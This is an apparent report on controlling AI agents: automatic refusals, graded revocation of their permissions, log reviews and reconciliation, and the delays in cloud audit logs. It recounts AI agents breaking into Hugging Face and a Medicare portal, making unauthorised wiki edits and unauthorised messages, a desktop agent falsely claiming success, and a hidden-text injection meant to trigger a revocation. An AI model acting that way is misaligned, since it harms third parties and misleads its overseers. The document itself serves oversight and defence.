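Sending all these alerts to a person can leave the company less safe than it looks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected an agent's commands during a coding task. Partway through, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

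Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and people working in a test environment may care less about damage than they would in their own projects. But the decline during a session fits the consent fatigue that NIST describes. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the whole plans the agent presents. Some of those rejections probably reflect taste, but the gap suggests that people look harder at a few large decisions than at many small ones.

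A company could let software refuse individual calls and have a person decide only whether an agent should keep its access. That person should be told what the agent tried to do, which rule or detector was triggered, what work is in progress, and what will happen if nobody answers.

### A graded response

Refusing a single call does little harm when the alert is false. In auto mode, the agent receives the refusal with a reason and usually finds another way to do the job. If the classifier refuses three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over the approvals. If no person is available, the software ends the agent's process. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, contained a refusal. If each refusal had ended the session, Gusto would have lost all of those sessions, including any that the classifier had stopped by mistake.

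If refusing the call isn't enough, the operator can restrict the agent in steps:

| Step | Effect at the workshop | Who decides | How access returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | The agent can make 3 calls a minute instead of 30 | Software, after one credible alert | Automatically, after an hour without another alert |
| Require approval | Every order waits for the manager | Software, after repeated alerts | The manager lifts the requirement |
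| Remove one permission | The agent can read stock levels but not place orders | Software for a clear rule violation, otherwise the person on duty | The manager restores it after somebody fixes the cause |
| Suspend | Every gateway refuses the agent, but its settings remain | The person on duty, or software if the evidence is strong or nobody answers in time | The manager and a technician both agree |
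| Revoke everything | Staff cancel every credential in the inventory | A person, once a compromise is confirmed or seems likely | Staff set the agent up again with new credentials |

The steps needn't happen in order. If the agent's key appears on a public website, the software should suspend the agent immediately. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by whether somebody can undo them and how much damage they could do. The same test works for revocation steps. Software can safely take those that are easy to reverse, while a person should decide on those that would take a day to repair.

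Slowing an agent down gives people more time to decide whether to revoke its permissions. If the agent that edits customer records makes 3 edits a minute instead of 30, people have 160 minutes to stop it instead of 16. A suspicious payment should still wait for approval, however slowly the agent is working.

Steps that wait for a person need a time limit. If nobody answers within five minutes, the software should suspend an agent that can make payments, but could leave one that only reads product data running slowly until morning. The person on duty should be able to suspend any agent without a second person's approval, since waiting for it lengthens the decision delay. Restoring access is rarely as urgent, so it can require two people. An administrator operates Okta's kill switch by hand, so it would need somebody on duty at all hours.

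When AWS finds a customer's key in public, it says it blocks certain actions with that key but doesn't disable it entirely, because doing so could disrupt production work. AWS then opens a support case and tells the customer to follow the instructions in it and not to remove the restriction themselves. But the key still works for everything AWS hasn't blocked, so the customer must replace it quickly.

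Blycha and colleagues propose writing a similar step into contracts. If ending an agent's authority would cause significant loss, the parties would narrow that authority instead, with notice periods agreed beforehand. AI providers can also restrict their customers. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Anthropic's usage policy allows it to slow, suspend or terminate a customer's access. A company whose agents all use one provider could lose every agent at once, so it should know how to appeal and which work people can take over.

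### What a wrong stop costs

A rough cost comparison can show when software should stop an agent automatically. Suppose each wrong stop costs $50 in staff time to check and restart the agent. In the example with a million calls, the company would make about 101 wrong stops for each correct one, costing $5,050, so automatic stopping would be worthwhile only if each correct stop prevented more than that in harm. With the second check, that threshold falls to about $280. An unauthorised change to a supplier's bank details could easily cost more than either amount, but a badly worded internal note would not.

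A stop does much more harm if it interrupts a transaction. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records to a new system by copying each record and then deleting the old one. If the gateways block the agent halfway through a record, that record may exist in both systems, and staff may update the wrong copy. Deleting first would be worse because the record could be lost from both.

When the operator suspects a fault rather than an attack, the gateway can give the agent two minutes to finish or reverse the record it has started, while refusing all its other calls. If an attacker may control the agent, the gateway should refuse all its calls, and a separate program with its own credential should repair the record. Both approaches require a log of the agent's completed steps, so developers have to plan for that log before the agent starts work.

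False alarms can also arrive all at once, which the average rates don't show. In April 2025 Microsoft discovered that it had been recording some users' refresh tokens by mistake. When it invalidated them, it inadvertently generated alerts that those users' credentials might be compromised, according to a company statement reproduced in Office 365 IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025). The article reports that its writer's account was blocked on a Saturday morning, while Microsoft's service health page showed no problem. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* says administrators reported mass lockouts at various organisations.

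Those were people's accounts, and the author unblocked his by resetting his password. An agent usually can't do that, so it may stay blocked until its owner notices. A company with 1,000 agents could limit the damage by letting software suspend at most 20 of them in ten minutes. After further alerts, the software would only hold the agents' riskier calls and notify a person. In a real attack on 50 agents, this would leave 30 of them with partial access for a while, which may be better than letting one faulty detector halt the whole company.

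### When somebody triggers the revocation on purpose

An automatic trigger also lets outsiders shut an agent down. Suppose a rival of the workshop's supplier hides text in a product listing that tells any AI agent reading it to open a forbidden address. If the workshop revokes its agent's permission the first time the agent tries to open that address, the rival has stopped the agent from buying without breaking into anything.

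Legitimate agents may be more likely than people to trigger a revocation by mistake. In another of Ghifiardi's lab runs, a legitimate agent used a decoy credential meant to expose intruders, and the system wrongly revoked its access. The run involved only one small model, but it undermines the assumption that only an attacker would touch a decoy.

The workshop's gateway should refuse the forbidden call and leave the agent's other permissions alone. If the agent tries again, the software can stop it from reading that supplier's listings, which removes the cause and lets the restocking continue. Repeated attempts from several sources would justify suspending the agent.

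A failed sign-in shows only that somebody tried to use the agent's name. Anyone who knows an account's name can enter wrong passwords, and some systems lock the account after too many. Elastic's *Microsoft Entra ID Exccessive Account Lockouts Detected*, a guide to investigating such lockouts, notes that a script with an outdated password can cause them too. The operator should slow down or block the source of the attempts and keep existing sessions running unless there is other evidence against the agent. If somebody presents a stolen token that is still valid, the operator should cancel that token and issue the agent a new one.

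The system that accepts revocation orders also needs protection. It should accept orders only from named people and detectors, verify their signatures, and reject resent copies of old orders. Otherwise, an outsider could send a false order instead of provoking a real one.

### Restoring access

Before restoring an agent, somebody has to find out why it triggered the alert. If a detector was wrong, the agent may need no changes. If an attacker had its credentials, restoring the old ones would let the attacker back in. The workshop's staff could work through the following steps:

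1. Finish or reverse any interrupted transactions, and cancel queued work that nobody wants any more.
2. Fix the cause, such as a misleading product listing, a leaked key or a badly written rule.
3. Issue new credentials unless staff are sure that nobody copied the old ones.
4. Restore permission to read, then to place small orders with approval, and finally the agent's normal limits.
5. Watch the first day's orders, and tell the manager when the agent is fully back.

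Time limits on restrictions should depend on the cause. A slowdown after a single doubtful alert can end automatically, so that agents don't accumulate restrictions that nobody remembers. A suspension for suspected theft should not end automatically, because an attacker could wait for it to end. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for knowledge bases that many agents edit, sets a deadline for repairing a broken agent in quarantine. If the operator misses the deadline, the agent faces the usual penalties, which range from warnings to a ban.

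The person who closes an alert also affects what the system flags later. When Entra flags an agent, an administrator can choose "confirm safe", which tells the system to avoid flagging similar activity, or "dismiss risk", which clears the alert but lets the system flag such activity again. Suppose the purchasing agent contacted an unfamiliar supplier because the manager had asked for a one-off quote. "Dismiss risk" would be the better choice, because the next unfamiliar supplier might belong to an attacker.

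## What periodic monitoring still has to do

A trigger can react only to behaviour that somebody expected or that looks unusual at the time. An agent may waste money for a month without breaking a rule, or keep a permission long after the job it was granted for has ended. To find such problems, people have to go back over the records. They can review who holds which permissions, search the logs across many sessions, and reconcile the agent's record with those of the bank, the supplier and the stock database.

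### Permissions nobody needs any more

In an access review, somebody goes through the inventory of credentials and asks each agent's owner which the agent still needs. Suppose the workshop's accountant took back the job of entering invoices in June, but nobody closed the purchasing agent's account in the accounting package. The account will never trigger an alert because the agent no longer uses it, but anyone who takes over the agent still could. A quarterly review would find the account after about six weeks on average and three months at worst. That may be soon enough for an account that only reads sales figures, but one that can pay invoices deserves a monthly check.

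If the company with 1,000 agents gives each of them eight permissions, its reviewers have 8,000 decisions to make. At 30 seconds each, that takes 67 hours, and the reviewers would probably start approving everything, as people do with permission prompts. Software can shorten the list by first withdrawing permissions that agents haven't used for 90 days. Reviewers then need to check only permissions that are new, have changed owner or could allow serious damage.

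A permission can look unused when it isn't. An agent may need it only for the yearly stocktake, or the log may omit the activity. CloudTrail, which records activity in a customer's AWS account, does not log "data events" by default, according to AWS's *CloudTrail concepts*. AWS classes running a function on its Lambda service as a data event, so an agent could run one every minute without the runs appearing in the default log. The company should therefore suspend an apparently unused permission for a few weeks before deleting it, so that staff can restore it quickly if something breaks.

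### Patterns across many sessions

A gateway usually checks one call at a time, and many detectors check one session at a time. Suppose an agent is allowed to read up to 50 customer records per session and runs ten sessions a day. In 30 days it could copy 15,000 records without ever exceeding its limit. A reviewer who groups a month's log entries by agent and counts the distinct customers will see this, provided the agent has its own identity in the log.

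OpenAI ran a search of this kind on the written reasoning of agents from one of its training runs, looking for unauthorised messages between them. The overall rate of such messages stayed roughly constant during training, but the rate of more serious ones, such as those that shared data, rose sharply. An alarm based on the overall rate would probably not have gone off.

### A month of purchases within every limit

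On 1 October the workshop's bookkeeper compares four records of the purchasing agent's September orders from its main supplier:

| Record | Orders | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own log | 40 | $2,900 |
| Supplier's invoices | 46 | $3,260 |
| Bank payments to the supplier | Paid weekly | $3,260 |
| Deliveries that staff entered in the stock database | 46 | $3,260 |

No order cost more than $140, and no seven-day total reached the $900 that would have required the manager's approval. The agent also stayed well within its weekly budget of $2,000, so nothing it did triggered a refusal by the live controls.

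The bookkeeper first matches the orders by number and finds six $60 orders that appear twice on the invoices, an hour apart. Each order's first attempt had timed out after reaching the supplier, so the ordering software sent it again. The agent's log records the first attempts as failures, so its total is $360 short.

If two of the duplicates arrived in the second half of September, the workshop can still return them within the supplier's two-week return period and recover $120, but it is too late to return the other $240 worth. A weekly reconciliation would have found every duplicate in time to return it.

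With the duplicates removed, all the records agree on 40 orders and $2,900. A bookkeeper who checked only that would miss the larger problem, which is that the agent ordered too many gloves. Twelve of the orders were for gloves, totaling 120 boxes at $8 each, although the workshop uses about 70 boxes a month. Staff had started keeping some of the boxes in a second storeroom, but every morning they counted only the main shelves and changed the database to match, so the agent read a low figure and ordered more. Each order was reasonable given that figure, but the workshop now has $400 worth of gloves it didn't need.

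Together, the two faults account for 23% of the month's spending. The workshop can prevent the first by having its gateway refuse a repeated order number, and limit the second by capping gloves at 80 boxes a month. Somebody also needs to count the stock in the second storeroom.

The outside records matter because an agent's own account of its work can be wrong. The desktop agent that Kumar and colleagues studied usually claimed success even when it failed. The agent can't change the bank's records, and it shouldn't have permission to change the supplier's.

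Real records rarely match this neatly. An order placed on 30 September may appear on an October invoice, and a supplier may split one order into two deliveries. The bookkeeper can carry unmatched items into the next reconciliation and investigate any that still don't match, but should investigate large or unfamiliar payments right away.

### What batch work does better

The workshop's reconciliation takes a spreadsheet and perhaps an hour of work. If the spreadsheet fails, the agent can still place orders, whereas a failed gateway either blocks legitimate work or lets unchecked calls through. A false alarm in a batch review also wastes only the reviewer's time, so the company can use a more sensitive detector than it would connect to an automatic stop, rank the results and have people examine the 50 most suspicious.

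Someone who doesn't run the live controls can carry out the review, which is an advantage because the people who configured a gateway may overlook the same problems it misses or be reluctant to report their mistakes. The Next Web describes an extreme case of outside review. In May, OpenAI agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers. Two people with no access to OpenAI's systems found the edits in late August by searching the open web. By the time Reuters reported the discovery on 4 September, OpenAI officials had known about the activity for weeks without making it public.

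Batch review can be expensive. *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* (The News International, 2026) reports that OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day on a retrospective search for unwanted actions by its agents. The company is working backwards month by month through 50 petabytes of data and has notified more than 100 organisations. Kitson (2026), in *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars*, attributes the delay in notifying the Australian state of New South Wales to the volume of data.

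Few companies have that much to search, but the case suggests that going through months of old records in a hurry costs far more than reading each day's records as they arrive. Companies that review their logs regularly also learn early whether the logs contain what an investigator would need.

### How late the logs are

A review can't find an action until its record arrives. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files* says records arrive an average of about 5 minutes after a call, but that this time "is not guaranteed". AWS's *Amazon CloudTrail FAQs*, published for its China service, says they typically arrive within 15 minutes. In AWS re:Post's *Why does CloudTrail take 10-15 minutes to log IAM user ConsoleLogin failures*, a customer reports waits of that length for failed sign-ins, and the reply explains that CloudTrail delivers events in batches. An operator would be wise to plan for a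 delay of at least 15 minutes.

Microsoft's audit records can take longer to appear. *Microsoft 365/Azure AD audit logs and reports latency data*, on michev.info, quotes Microsoft as saying that records for core services, such as Exchange and SharePoint, are typically available after 60 to 90 minutes. Other services may take longer, and Microsoft doesn't commit to a time. An older Microsoft training page gives a range of 30 minutes to 24 hours. With a 90-minute delay, an agent making 30 calls a minute could make 2,700 calls before the first one appeared in the log.

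Delays in log data matter less for periodic reviews than for incident response. Microsoft says the date of an account's last sign-in can take up to 24 hours to update in Entra, which hardly affects a quarterly access review. It also warns that when a customer first sends activity logs to its Log Analytics tool, they can take up to three days to appear. An operator who sets this up during an incident may get nothing useful until the incident is over.

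Periodic reviews can also miss records that arrive late. Suppose a program runs every midnight and reads the records dated the day that just ended. If records arrive 90 minutes late, those from 22:30 onwards won't be there yet, and the next night's run will skip them because of their date, so they will never be reviewed. The program should select records by arrival time, or read the previous two days' records and discard those it has already reviewed. It should also sort records by event time before looking for a sequence of actions, since AWS warns that CloudTrail's files don't list events in order.

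### What the logs leave out

By default, CloudTrail records management events, which are mostly changes to an account's settings and resources. The customer has to turn on logging for data events, which cover what an agent does with those resources, such as opening a stored file. CloudTrail can flag unusual activity, but this is also off by default.

Google Cloud has a similar gap. It always logs administrative changes, but most services don't log access to data until the customer turns that logging on. BigQuery, its data-analysis service, is the exception. An operator can check coverage and delay at any provider by having a test agent read a labelled file, then timing how long the record takes to appear.

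Turning on the missing logs after an incident won't recover the earlier records. New records may not start right away either, because CloudTrail keeps using the old settings until the change has spread to all its locations, according to AWS's *Managing data consistency in CloudTrail*.

The search tool can also omit records. Practical 365's *Purview Audit Standard Searches Still Malfunctioning* reported that a common command for searching Microsoft's audit log returned only 120 records, without a warning, unless the user added a particular parameter. Microsoft may have fixed this since, but a reviewer should be suspicious of any search that returns a round number, or the same number every time. Comparing the number of log entries with the gateway's count of calls would reveal most such omissions.

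### Two incidents at OpenAI

Two incidents in 2026 show how long detection can take even at a company with plenty of monitoring. Both involved agents that OpenAI was training or testing without the full set of safeguards used in its products.

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report describes live alerts before and after the attack:

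| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff on call investigate and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After a second alert, staff take an affected service offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that somebody has attacked it |
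| 19 July | OpenAI receives another alert, with no apparent link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI identifies its agents as the likely attackers and starts to contain them |

OpenAI made the connection nine days after the attack began, by comparing records with Hugging Face. OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after its own breach.

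OpenAI says its monitoring of agents' reasoning had focused on internal coding work instead of research. It does not blame the delay on batch review. The company claims its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) judges the earlier monitoring inadequate and calls near-real-time monitoring critical.

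Faster alerts would probably have helped, but the first alert came two weeks before the break-in and staff let the test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on several others. Under OpenAI's new rule, staff should pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. This rule may therefore matter more than the company's wider monitoring. OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting a problem, so an hour can still pass between detection and the pause.

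By 23 July, staff had reported that all work using the family of models behind most of the attack had stopped. In a later check, they found another, little-used version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

In the other incident, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had opened public and non-public files, but that the government did not believe the agent had accessed personal information.

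Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline of the breach from documents released by the government. The agent entered the portal early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the US). OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 55 days later, after finding it in a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI says in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* that it started the review after the Hugging Face incident, so at least 32 of those days passed before the review began.

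Telling the Australian government took another month. OpenAI emailed a public address for security tips on 10 September at 2.42 a.m., and staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, found the message in a "daily sweep" almost 36 hours later. A sweep every 24 hours should have found it sooner, so either an earlier sweep missed the email or the sweeps were more than 24 hours apart. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email.

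The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI has apologised, is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, and has promised to notify affected organisations immediately, even if it has only partial information. Any company that reviews logs needs a similar arrangement for notification. The reviewer should know whom to tell and how soon, and somebody should monitor the address that receives the warning.

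### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed general rules on these subjects, but its requirements for logging and stopping apply only to "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education and credit decisions. The workshop's purchasing agent would not normally be high-risk, though an agent that ranked job applicants would.

A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. It must be designed so that its overseers can halt it safely with a stop button or similar procedure. The organisation using the system must monitor it and suspend its use if there is reason to think the system presents a serious risk. Both the developer and the organisation using it must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

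The Act therefore requires live controls and records, but it sets no maximum propagation delay and no interval for reviewing the logs. A company could comply with the logging rule and still not discover a problem for months. It also needs to check how long its logs are kept. Microsoft's training page lists a retention period of 180 days for audit records, but six months is 181 to 184 days, so a company relying on that log alone could fall a few days short. AWS stores CloudTrail's log files indefinitely unless the customer chooses otherwise.

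The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed the law's high-risk duties, giving companies more time to prepare. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

The EU's existing rules for algorithmic trading go further on reconciliation. Investment firms must compare their trading logs with information from exchanges, brokers and other partners, in real time if the partners supply it in real time. A company whose supplier offers a live order feed could likewise reconcile its records as orders arrive instead of monthly.

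OpenAI told the Australian parliamentary inquiry that it would support mandatory reporting of breaches. The Australian government may introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

### A schedule for both kinds of control

Periodic checks should be frequent enough to find harm while the company still has some days left to reverse it. If the harm is irreversible, a periodic check can only confirm that the live control is working. The schedule below would suit the workshop or a company with many agents, though a company with riskier agents would shorten the intervals.

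| Risk | Live control | Periodic check |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible actions, such as deletions or payments to a new payee | Refuse the call or hold it for a person | Monthly review of which agents can make such calls |
| Fast overspending | Hard limit with reservations | Weekly comparison with bank and supplier records |
| Duplicate orders | Refuse a repeated order number | Weekly match against the supplier's invoices |
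| Slow overbuying or split purchases | Seven-day totals and caps on individual items | Monthly comparison of purchases with actual use |
| A stolen credential | Suspend the agent and revoke the credential | Weekly search for unfamiliar services and sign-ins |
| Data copied gradually over many sessions | Daily cap on records read | Monthly count of records read by each agent |
| Permissions nobody needs | An end date on every permission | Quarterly access review, monthly for payments |
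| A revocation that misses a service | Receipts from every gateway | Quarterly drill |
| Missing or late logs | Alert when a log stops arriving | Weekly test with a labelled call |
| Mistakes by the people who run the controls | Two people to restore a suspended agent | Twice-yearly review by somebody independent |
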